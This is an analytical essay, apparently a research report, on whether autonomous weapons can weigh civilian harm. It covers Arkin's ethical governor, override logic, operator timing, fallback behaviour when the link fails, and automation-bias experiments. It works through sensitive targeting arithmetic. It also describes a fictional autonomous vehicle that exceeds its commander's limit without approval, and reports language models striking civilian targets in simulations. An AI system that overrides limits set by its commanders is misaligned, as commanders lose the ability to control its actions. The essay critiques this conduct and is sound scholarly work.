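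The governor then checks the statements against a list of prohibitions. Some, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the law of war and stay in the software permanently. Others come from the rules of engagement for one mission. The governor blocks any attack that violates a prohibition. If the attack violates none, the governor checks for an obligation, an instruction from the commander to attack this kind of target in these circumstances. Without one, the weapon does not fire, even at a lawful target. This partly answers Heyns's fear that autonomous weapons would attack everything the law allows, although Arkin's robot could not choose to spare a target that its orders covered.

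The governor estimates collateral harm only after that. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and tries the positions from which the aircraft could release it. For each position that violates no prohibition, it adds up the expected casualties and the damage to buildings, a total called "carnage" in the design. It keeps the position with the lowest total and checks that total against a table with five levels of military necessity, which allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the total is too high, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it vetoes the attack and reports the reason.

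One demonstration re-created an incident from 2006, when American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor vetoed the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a simulated drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Those people were in the same position as the farmer beside the ammunition dump, because the software had counted their possible deaths and the table allowed them.

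Arkin's team made up the table's values for the demonstration. Some features of the prototype also fit the law badly. At level 5 the table sets no upper limit on civilian harm, whereas the proportionality rule applies however valuable the target is. The search also stops at the first weapon that passes, even if a smaller one would do the job with fewer deaths, although Article 57 requires attackers to minimise harm. Programmers could correct both faults fairly easily, but someone would still have to decide what belongs in the table.

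### The override and the record

The governor came with a second component, the "responsibility advisor", which recorded who had accepted what. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how it worked. Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, which the system verifies. The operator chooses a mission that a commander has already approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to use force, one at a time, alongside news reports of similar cases. The system then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

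During the mission, people can override the governor in either direction. One operator can stop an attack instantly, but forcing an attack that the governor has vetoed requires separate coded authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The screen lists every rule that they would be breaking, and the operator must acknowledge each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it might be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. Operators could still show mercy by cancelling an attack.

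The proposed override logic has a flaw that matters in a case like the minibus. Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's decision and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. The operator might see the minibus first and press stop, and a second later the governor might detect it too and withdraw its permission. Taken literally, the logic would then reverse the governor's veto and allow the weapon to fire. The requirement for two people ought to prevent this, but a separate stop signal that always blocks firing would be safer.

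The advisor had very little testing. One experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This did not show that real operators would read the warnings or act differently because of them.

### The minibus and the governor

Arkin's simulated drone checked each attack before releasing a bomb. A weapon that is itself the munition could repeat the same checks until impact, since the governor recalculates its evidence in every cycle. When the minibus stops beside the launcher, the governor confirms that the launcher is a valid target inside the permitted area. There is no hospital or landmark nearby, and the commander's order to destroy launchers creates the obligation to attack. The estimate of expected deaths rises from one to five.

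Suppose the table counts one expected death as low damage, two to five as medium and more than five as high. The weapon breaks off if the commander rated the launcher at level 2, but strikes if the rating was level 3. The facts on the road are the same in both cases, so whether the people in the minibus live or die depends on a number entered before launch.

The governor does not use *p*, the chance that the launcher fires first. Arkin and colleagues wanted a system that could err only "on the side of not firing", which assumes that holding fire is the safe mistake. That assumption fails when harm is unavoidable in the strict sense. A commander could allow for the danger to the town by giving the launcher a higher level, but that level would stay fixed during the flight.

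Engineers could add *p* to the design. Let *m* be the number of expected civilian deaths that the commander would accept to destroy the launcher for purely military reasons, and count each expected death in the town equally with one in the minibus. The weapon would then strike if

*m* + 12*p* > 5.

With *m* = 2 and *p* = 0.3, the left side is 5.6 and the weapon strikes. If *m* is 1, the left side is 4.6 and the weapon breaks off. It also breaks off if *m* is 2 and *p* is 0.2, which gives 4.4. The weapon's sensors can supply the 5, but *m* has to come from the commander and *p* from the intelligence staff, and a small change in *m* or *p* reverses the result. Someone must also decide whether to count the town's residents at all, and Gisel's experts disagreed about that.

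Searching for a less harmful attack might help more than weighing the harm. If approaching from the far side of the launcher reduced the expected deaths from 5 to 3, a strike would lead to fewer expected deaths than breaking off whenever *p* was above 0.25, instead of 0.42. Software could work through the possible angles in twenty seconds, which is too little time for an operator.

### Later work on the idea

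Arkin reviewed the progress of this research in a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). His group had adapted the governor for a small robot that steps in when the relationship between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver goes wrong. The US Naval Postgraduate School had tested similar constraints to keep undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas. Arkin thought use in battle was "likely a decade or two away".

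The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has since begun studying how to test such machines. Its ASIMOV programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous weapon is ready for it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations and quoted the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, as saying, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme is not developing autonomous systems or algorithms for them, so its work is closer to testing a system like Arkin's governor than to building one.

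Three researchers at the University of New South Wales, one of the seven contractors, tried to derive the weights automatically. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose running many simulated attacks and scoring each for proportionality and for force protection, which represents military advantage. They then calculate each score's weight from how much the score varies. They suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

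In their example, one scenario scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and another scores 8 and 10. One formula gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46, which put the first scenario ahead by 9.94 to 8.92. A different formula gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93, which put the second ahead by 9.86 to 4.77. So the choice of formula determines which scenario ranks as better for using the weapon.

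The formulas also rest on doubtful ethical reasoning. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties are high in every scenario, and so vary little, they should receive less weight. This makes sense for choosing among attacks that would all kill the same number of people, but those deaths are still a reason not to attack at all. The formula that favoured proportionality gives more weight to a score when an expert's predictions about its variation disagree with the simulation. If the expert had predicted that variation exactly, proportionality would have received no weight. The method assumes that someone has already found an acceptable way to measure proportionality, which critics consider the hardest part.

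David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, now thinks engineers could train an AI system to weigh military effect against civilian harm, using weights that commanders set and can adjust. The system would log those weights so that other people could examine and challenge them, which is rarely possible with a decision someone made in three seconds under fire. In 2014 Omand chaired a commission that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons for ground operations in line with the Geneva Conventions. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, based on a talk he gave in June 2026, explains why he changed his mind. His proposal is Arkin's governor with a trained model in place of hand-written rules, but he offers no test results for it.

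General-purpose language models show what can happen when nobody sets how much weight civilian harm should get. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated international crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choosing the actions. All three attacked some civilian targets, with Llama averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, and the models tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. These models are now old, and Drinkall did not adapt them for military use, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the differences between the models support his point that an armed force choosing a model is also choosing how much harm to accept.

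Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that large language models are not right for autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon is not using them that way. The models can still influence an attack by advising the people who plan it. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, object that AI companies' "red lines" set a very low bar because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons.

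### Heller on tired and frightened soldiers

Any such machine will make mistakes, but people do too. Heller argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger.

Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother shouts at her children as they play with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects a person to understand the scene better than a machine would. Heller agrees that a soldier might, in ideal conditions. He then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. If the toy guns look real and the boys are fifteen, this soldier may well shoot them.

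Heller supports the argument with psychological experiments. American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think that other people had guns. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system made different decisions about aircraft depending on whether misleading information came early or late.

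The Patriot experiment most resembles the minibus case, because the operators were watching a screen and had to interpret conflicting signs. Someone who has just confirmed that a road is empty may be slow to believe that it no longer is. The other two experiments are about recognising a threat, so they are more relevant to accidents than to proportionality. All three measured people's errors, but none tested a weapon's software on the same scenes. Heller's conclusion that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers is therefore a forecast, though a reasonable one for tasks such as recognising objects.

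Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports from Gaza that software for generating large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the software was not accurate enough. These reports give some reason for caution about Heller's claim, since they suggest that an army may use faster machines to carry out more strikes instead of checking each one more carefully. They don't test the claim directly, because the software advised people and did not attack on its own.

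Heller's comparison of the machine with a tired operator also leaves out the limit set in the minibus case. A rested staff chose that limit hours earlier, so combat stress is no argument against it. To justify letting the machine weigh the harm, its supporters would have to show that it does better than a simple instruction to break off.

### Whether a machine can make an ethical decision

Some critics think a machine cannot make an ethical decision, however accurate it becomes. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) presents a dilemma. If a weapon follows rules that people gave it, it only carries out their will, even if it has learned to apply the rules in ways they cannot predict. If it could reflect on those rules and reject them, it would be making its own decisions, but no army could rely on it.

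Heller accepts much of the first half. He writes that autonomous weapons do not "decide" at all, and that whenever one uses lethal force, the people who chose its targeting rules have decided to kill. Arkin and Omand do not claim that their machines would be moral agents either. The disagreement is about whether a decision made through rules is good enough for a situation the people who chose the rules never saw. Heller could say that the commander judged the minibus case by choosing *m*. Bellaby would object that the commander must then take the blame for deaths they could neither predict nor prevent.

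If Heller is right, letting the machine weigh the harm takes less judgment away from the commander than it first appears. When a governor uses the commander's weights, the commander is still judging before launch, but through a formula instead of a fixed limit. This is less true of a model that learned its weights from training data, because no commander chose them.

### Whether software can compute proportionality

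A narrower objection is that machines can follow rules, but no one can turn proportionality into a rule. Heller notes that armed forces already have formal methods for estimating civilian harm, which software could apply. He concedes that it would be much harder for a machine to assess the military advantage or judge whether the harm is excessive. Even Michael Schmitt, a lawyer who supports the use of autonomous weapons, thought it unlikely that machines would soon assess military advantage robustly.

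Heller reports several views on the comparison itself. Elliot Winter proposes expressing both sides in lives and injuries, so that software can compare like with like. Heller doubts that this is always possible and quotes an earlier article by Jeroen van den Boogaard, who pointed out that the two sides are often dissimilar. For example, an attacker may have to compare the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and the four soldiers inside. Jarna Petman denies that any fixed rate, such as three civilians per tank, could be right in all circumstances. Peter Asaro argues that the values do not exist beforehand, because people partly create them in making the judgment.

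Winter's method suits the minibus case better than most, because planners can roughly count the people the launcher threatens. But it covers only the 12*p* in the formula. The rest of the advantage, *m*, includes the launcher's importance to the campaign, and converting that into lives raises the difficulty van den Boogaard described. Asaro's argument seems too strong, because it would also count against any commander who sets a casualty limit in advance. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that values someone chose in advance may need revising when a case is unlike anything they had in mind.

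Heller replies that soldiers are no better at these comparisons, and that many military lawyers doubt whether people can truly apply the test. He adds that machines could avoid the problem in some settings, such as when they attack submarines far from civilians or use explosives so small and precise that they harm only the target. A tiny charge would help less against a launcher loaded with missiles, because the missiles themselves may explode.

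His main reply only partly succeeds. To show that people judge proportionality badly, he would need correct answers to compare with theirs, and different armed forces have given radically different answers to the same hypothetical case. Without agreed answers, nobody can show that machines would judge it better either. The reason for leaving the judgment to commanders may be that they have the authority to choose and must defend their choice to others, whether or not they are more accurate than machines.

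Better AI could still remove several of the objections. It could distinguish a minibus from a military truck, estimate how many passengers would die and find a safer angle of approach. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that a machine could ever judge whether a particular person is a legitimate target, but that doubt is about the machine's ability, which might improve. A model might even learn to predict a particular commander's decisions, though it would also copy that commander's mistakes.

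Better sensors or reasoning could not determine the correct *m*, because *m* expresses how much civilian harm someone is prepared to accept for a military gain. Nor could they settle whether a death the weapon causes should count the same as one it fails to prevent. But the chance *p* depends on facts about the launcher and its crew, so software that combined more intelligence could narrow the range of 0.2 to 0.7. If the crew is still waiting for orders, some uncertainty will remain, and a person will have to set how high the risk to the town must be before the weapon strikes beside the minibus.

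## Whether a weapon can be built so that a person can still guide it

An operator can choose between the minibus and the town at the last moment only if the weapon can still receive an instruction and act on it. People who want a person to judge each attack need such a weapon. Those who would leave the judgment to the commander before launch, or to software in flight, do not need one, though they may still want it as a safeguard. Ekelhof's distributed control fits either design. Whether a person can judge each attack depends partly on what engineers can build, and on what a military gives up to have it.

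### Weapons that people can already call off

Several weapons in service let a person intervene after launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that most loitering munitions are designed to operate under human supervision. Some carry sensors and a radio link, so the user can watch and intervene. With others, a separate surveillance system monitors the munition and the area around it. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, advertises a "wave-off" function for its small Switchblade 300 munition, which lets the operator abandon an attack in flight and try again. The US Navy can redirect newer versions of its Tomahawk cruise missile to a different target by satellite. The NATO pilot who steered a weapon away from a church and into the woods in 1999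 had similar control.

In all these cases a person picks the target, so the operator knows roughly when the attack will come and what to look for. But an operator who has sent a weapon to search an area may learn only seconds before the strike that it has found a launcher.

The robotic sentry gun is probably the closest existing example of a weapon that refers its decisions to a person. According to Boulanin and colleagues, current models detect a target and then pass control to a command centre, where someone decides whether to fire. This would be harder with a weapon diving at a launcher because, unlike a fixed gun, it keeps getting closer while the person decides.

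Armed forces have also used weapons with much less supervision. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) cites as examples Israel's Harpy and an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which the US Navy withdrew in the 1990s. It notes that such weapons had raised little ethical concern despite being highly autonomous.

### Fourteen seconds

The time in which an operator can intervene is shorter than the time to impact. Suppose that the weapon in the minibus case has a live link and alerts the operator as soon as the minibus stops, 20 seconds before impact. The picture takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to come back, 2 seconds in all. In the last 4 seconds the weapon is too close to turn away. That leaves

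20 − 2 − 4 = 14 seconds.

These figures are invented, but the two deductions apply to any weapon with a remote operator. Boulanin and colleagues say the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. In the minibus case, a total delay of 16 seconds would leave the operator no time.

If the alert came 40 seconds before impact, the operator would have 40 − 2 − 4 = 34 seconds. Doubling the warning more than doubles the usable time, because the same 6 seconds are deducted either way. But at 50 metres per second, the weapon is 1 kilometre from the launcher when 20 seconds remain and 2 kilometres away when 40 remain, and from 2 kilometres its camera may not distinguish a minibus from a military truck. At half the speed, an alert at 1 kilometre would also give 40 seconds of warning, but the weapon would be easier to shoot down.

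In this case the minibus has not yet stopped when 40 seconds remain, so the software would have to send an alert about every approaching vehicle. If one in five of those vehicles stops beside the launcher, four out of five alerts will be about vehicles that drive on.

Two alerts may also reach one operator at the same moment, from two weapons attacking different launchers. If the operator divides the time equally, each alert gets 7 seconds, or 17 with the earlier warning. People rarely divide their attention equally, though, and an operator who spends 10 seconds on the first minibus has 4 left for the second, or 24 with the earlier warning.

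Such collisions need not be rare. If five weapons attack at once and each has a 10 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least two alerts is about 8 per cent, assuming the alerts are independent. Often the alerts won't be independent, because a market day or a blocked main road can send traffic past every launcher in the area.

More staff would help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that running uncrewed vehicles safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. A single weapon with one payload would need three people, and five such weapons would need eleven. A military that bought autonomous weapons to use fewer people would be reluctant to follow that rule.

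### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

A military can make last-second decisions less common by restricting the weapon beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues divide the means of control into limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and supervision by someone who can intervene. They expect most uses to need all three, in proportions that depend on the weapon, the place and the users.

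Each limit makes the weapon less useful. A launcher can drive out of a small search area, and a weapon with little time to search may never find it. The target profile is the set of features that the software must match before it attacks. A narrow profile protects trucks that merely resemble launchers, but if it requires raised launch tubes, the weapon will miss a launcher that is still driving to its firing position. A narrower profile also prevents mainly accidents. In the minibus case, the software has identified the launcher correctly, and even an exact description of the launcher would not protect people who stop beside it.

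Control over the surroundings means keeping civilians away, for example with fences, warnings or a declared exclusion zone. It works best at sea and in the air, where armed forces can warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, armies marked and fenced minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to protect civilians, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. An attacker can't fence off a road that the enemy holds, and a warning to drivers would also alert the launcher's crew.

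Boulanin and colleagues developed their scheme partly at a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where the participants, including Ekelhof, applied it to fictional but realistic uses on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues agree with Ekelhof that control is spread over many people. But they insist that those people's earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use, and they warn that spreading control may weaken each person's sense of moral responsibility. For weapons that attack objects, they would dispense with supervision only in narrow circumstances, where the other limits make the user reasonably certain that no protected people are at risk. A road open to civilian traffic is unlikely to meet that condition.

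The workshop produced expert judgments about which limits a weapon would need. It did not measure how well those limits protect civilians.

### When the weapon should send an alert

Few operators could watch an empty landscape attentively for an hour, so engineers have to choose when the weapon should refer a decision to a person. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its target area than when it is armed and searching there. Within that area, the weapon could send an alert when a vehicle enters the zone where the explosion would kill, when the software's identification of an object is uncertain, or when nobody has looked at the road for five minutes.

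If a weapon alerts its operator only when its software recognizes civilians, it will send no alert when the software mistakes the minibus for a second launcher. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human fail-safe for this kind of error. A weapon that sent the operator a live picture before every strike would avoid this problem, but it would take up more of the operator's time and depend on a radio signal that the enemy might detect or jam.

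Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend that the Dutch armed forces work out which functions can become more autonomous without raising major ethical concerns, and suggest movement control and computer vision as examples. Letting software steer the weapon seems harmless enough. Computer vision is a more doubtful example, because in a weapon that relies on alerts, it determines whether the operator is alerted to the minibus.

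### What the operator sees

An operator with 14 seconds can read very little. Boulanin and colleagues collect advice from research on how people supervise robots. The advice includes designing the screen to show how accurate its information is likely to be, perhaps with colours, and to help the operator understand the wider situation.

For the minibus, a useful screen might show the live picture, with the software's label ("minibus, about eight people") marked as likely but uncertain. Beside the picture, it might show the five expected deaths from a strike and the intelligence staff's range for *p*, the chance that the launcher fires first, with the time of that estimate. A single figure such as 0.45 would be quicker to read, but it would hide that reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even value of 0.42. The clock should count down to the last moment when a command can still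 work. A countdown to impact would overstate the operator's remaining time by about six seconds.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists three essential components of meaningful human control. Operators must have sufficient information, they must make informed, conscious decisions, and they must be properly trained to use a weapon that is well designed and tested. Horowitz and Scharre based these components on campaigners' statements and on how armed forces use existing weapons. One of their examples is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. They think the pilot has meaningful control, although everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers.

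By this reasoning, an operator looking at a screen can know enough to judge. But the three components do not explicitly include the ability to stop the weapon after launch. A commander with a well-tested weapon and good information about the road might satisfy them at launch, before the minibus arrived.

### Diverting the weapon or making it wait

An abort command has to send the weapon somewhere. Boulanin and colleagues mention weapons that stop, destroy themselves or return to a set area when something goes wrong. In the minibus case, if the weapon blows itself up near the road, debris may hit the minibus. If it comes down in a field, a farmer may later find an unexploded warhead. If it flies home with a live warhead, it endangers the people who launched it. Planners can reduce these risks by choosing empty ground along the route beforehand, provided the weapon has enough height and fuel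 to reach it.

A weapon with an engine may also be able to circle and try again, which could be better than either striking or breaking off. Suppose that it can circle for two minutes, that the minibus has an even chance of leaving in that time, and that the launcher has a 5 per cent chance of firing. If the launcher has not fired after two minutes, the weapon strikes, killing an expected one person if the minibus has gone and five if it hasn't. The expected number of deaths is

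0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.6 + 2.85 = 3.45.

Striking at once leads to 5 expected deaths, and breaking off leads to 12*p*. On these figures, waiting leads to fewer deaths than breaking off whenever *p* is above about 0.29. Waiting would also give the operator two more minutes to think and consult headquarters, and the operator could still break off at the end.

Designing a weapon so that it can circle back for a second approach could save more lives than giving the operator a better way to choose between two bad outcomes. This is not an option for a gliding bomb, or for a weapon that is likely to be shot down while it circles.

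### When the operator lacks the authority

The operator's answer may not be enough. Any operator can have the power to stop the weapon, because calling off a strike needs no permission to kill. But under the approval limit of two deaths, only the general could allow a strike expected to kill five people. If passing on the alert takes 5 seconds, the general, who has probably been thinking about something else, has 9 seconds left to decide.

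The general could instead delegate the decision beforehand. The order might allow the operator to accept up to five expected deaths if there is intelligence that the crew is preparing to fire. The operator would then have the full 14 seconds, but the general would have weighed five deaths without knowing about this minibus. Alternatively, an officer with the necessary authority could sit beside the operator throughout the attack and see what the operator sees, but few armed forces have enough senior officers to do this for every weapon in the air.

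### When nobody answers

Communication links fail, enemies jam them, and operators may be busy with another alert. The weapon then follows the default its designers or commanders have chosen. It may break off unless the operator approves the strike, or strike unless the operator objects. If the operator doesn't respond, the weapon spares the people in the minibus under the first default and kills some of them under the second.

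Breaking off an attack is a choice about who bears the risk. It leads to fewer expected deaths than striking when *p* is below 0.42, and to more when *p* is above it. The officer or engineer who set the default made that choice for every case in which nobody answers. If a military expects to lose the link in three attacks out of ten, the default will decide those three, however well the operators handle the others.

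There are still good reasons to make breaking off the default. The law nearly always permits it, and it leaves the general's authority intact. Many people also think that killing the passengers is worse than failing to prevent deaths that the launcher's crew would cause. But an enemy who discovers this default can protect launchers by jamming the link. Boulanin and colleagues would deal with jamming by relying more on the other limits, such as restrictions on the type of target and a fail-safe.

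The default can also depend on what the weapon has detected. For example, the weapon could break off only if it has sent an alert about civilians and received no answer. It would then still attack a launcher on a road that appears empty, even when the enemy is jamming the link. This would make jamming less useful to the enemy, but the people in the minibus would depend entirely on the software to detect them.

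A commander could write such instructions down before launch. In an earlier chapter, *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients specify what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A directive for the minibus case might tell the weapon to break off if nobody answers, unless the staff's latest estimate of *p* is above 0.42. If the staff always estimated *p* exactly, this rule would save about one life on average compared with always breaking off, for *p* in the earlier range of 0.2 to 0.7. Real estimates would be less accurate and might be hours old. The commander, like the patient, also has to imagine the situation in advance and may imagine it wrongly.

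### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would give the machine more freedom when the link fails. They think meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, suits war badly because it needs a continuous link that an enemy can attack, and because waiting for a person can cancel the advantage of a fast machine. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate officer under "mission command", in which a commander explains a task's purpose and limits and lets the subordinate decide how to carry it out.

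They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden under trees. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When the vehicle raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and only reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour without waiting. When the news reaches the commander, the vehicle is already partway along the detour, and the commander approves it.

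Most people would want the vehicle to go on, since the soldier may die if it stops. The example shows how hard it is to write a good default, because here stopping is the dangerous option. It also doesn't explain what the 5 per cent limit was for. The order required a message and a recommendation, but did not say whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply. Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as exceeding the commander's limit to serve the mission's purpose, and present this as the system working well.

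The same reasoning would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose the commander wants to protect the town and has set a limit of one civilian near the launcher. The weapon detects the minibus, sends a message and gets no answer. If its software may relax a limit to serve the commander's purpose, it could strike anyway to save the town. The people in the minibus would have been safer with a cruder machine that could not relax the limit. A commander using this approach would therefore need to separate preferences, which the machine may trade against each other, from limits, which it may not cross without permission. Hepworth and colleagues do want the machine to operate within certified bounds, but in their story a bound is relaxed.

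They also foresee machines that delegate parts of a task to other machines. An abort command would then have to reach every machine that had received a part, which could use up several of the operator's 14 seconds.

Their proposal is a concept, illustrated with a fictional story. They describe the vehicle as a theoretical view of how the technology might develop. One of the unsolved problems they list is how to measure a machine's "understanding" of a commander's purpose.

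### Records and oversight after launch

When a weapon explodes, it usually destroys its own memory. To learn why it hit a launcher beside a minibus, investigators need the data it transmitted about what it detected, and the control station's record of what the operator saw and did. Without timestamps, they can't tell whether the operator chose to strike or sent an abort command that arrived a second too late. If the link failed, data from the last part of the flight may be missing, so the settings that people chose before launch become the main evidence.

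Records are central to the work of Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch army officer. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from a Dutch definition under which nobody can stop an autonomous weapon's attack once it is under way. She therefore asks how people can oversee such weapons before, during and after use. Her framework has nine boxes, one for each of three layers in each of these periods. The technical layer is the weapon, the sociotechnical layer is the people who use it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. For an autonomous weapon, the boxes contain roughly the following.

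| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Gap: no independent body monitors the attack | Review of the mission |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement | Gap: nobody controls the weapon's particular actions | After-action report |
| Technical | People set the target criteria | The weapon corrects its own course towards the goal | Assessment of the damage |

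The governance gap also exists with ordinary weapons, since no outside institution watches a pilot's attack as it happens. The minibus case is an example of the sociotechnical gap. Verdiesen accepts that people might be able to influence weapons with less autonomy, but leaves open whether they could effectively supervise such fast and complex systems.

To narrow both gaps, she adapts a method called the Glass Box, which treats the weapon as a sealed unit and checks only what people can observe. Users first turn a value, such as sparing civilians, into specific requirements. One might be that someone has checked the traffic within 35 minutes of the planned strike, or that the weapon breaks off when more than one civilian is near. Afterwards, users compare what happened with the requirements and use any violations to improve the rules for the next mission. An officer can carry out these checks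 without understanding the weapon's software.

Verdiesen built a simulation of this process for a military surveillance drone, which she calls a toy example. Users set criteria before the flight, and the simulation reports deviations afterward. It does not monitor the drone during the flight, because she assumes that a failed link or electronic attack, for example, may make communication impossible. The simulation shows that such checks can be written down and run in order. In the minibus case, though, they would reveal the violation only after the strike, when they could protect only people in later minibuses.

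Even that benefit depends on someone using the findings. Verdiesen observes that the lessons of a mission often do not reach the people who write the next mandate. One likely reason is that the UN or NATO writes the mandate, while each country reviews its own part in the mission.

Schipper (2025), in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis, examined how the Glass Box framework would fit the Dutch army, using three policy documents and eleven interviews with people in operational, legal and technical roles. He found it useful for locating gaps in oversight but weak at prescribing how to close them. It was particularly limited for norms such as proportionality, which are hard to turn into observable behaviour. For example, people can easily check whether a weapon stayed inside its permitted area, but they cannot tell from a flight record whether five deaths were excessive.

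Neither study tested the framework on a weapon in flight. A trial of the link would be fairly simple to design. Testers could fly unarmed weapons at dummy launchers, drive vehicles up to the launchers at unpredictable moments, and jam the signal on some flights. They would record how often an abort command reached the weapon before the last four seconds, and what the weapon did when no command arrived.

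## Whether people judge well when the machine asks them

Even with a working link and 14 usable seconds, the operator may not improve the outcome. Unlike Heller's tired and frightened soldiers, who mostly judge alone, this operator judges with a machine's answer on the screen. The operator may accept a wrong label because the software is usually right (automation bias), or overrule a correct one out of distrust (algorithm aversion).

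### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a task that resembles military work. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with either 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

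In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI teammate, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers on an AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who had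 got none right.

The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, since the advice may have been correct. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, while those with a lot were right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

### West Point cadets

Ordinary adults may behave differently from officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger. Their main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

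Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group, who were members of the public, did so in 9.0 per cent. But these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still in testing, but this made little difference to the comparison group.

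Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. If so, distrust would be a much bigger problem than excessive trust. However, the number of rounds casts doubt on this result. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of rounds with AI advice is

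236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524.

Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but that would have left far fewer than the 516 they count. They seem to have counted cadets who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer as having "rejected" correct advice. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so such cases probably make up most of the 44.4 per cent counted as rejections.

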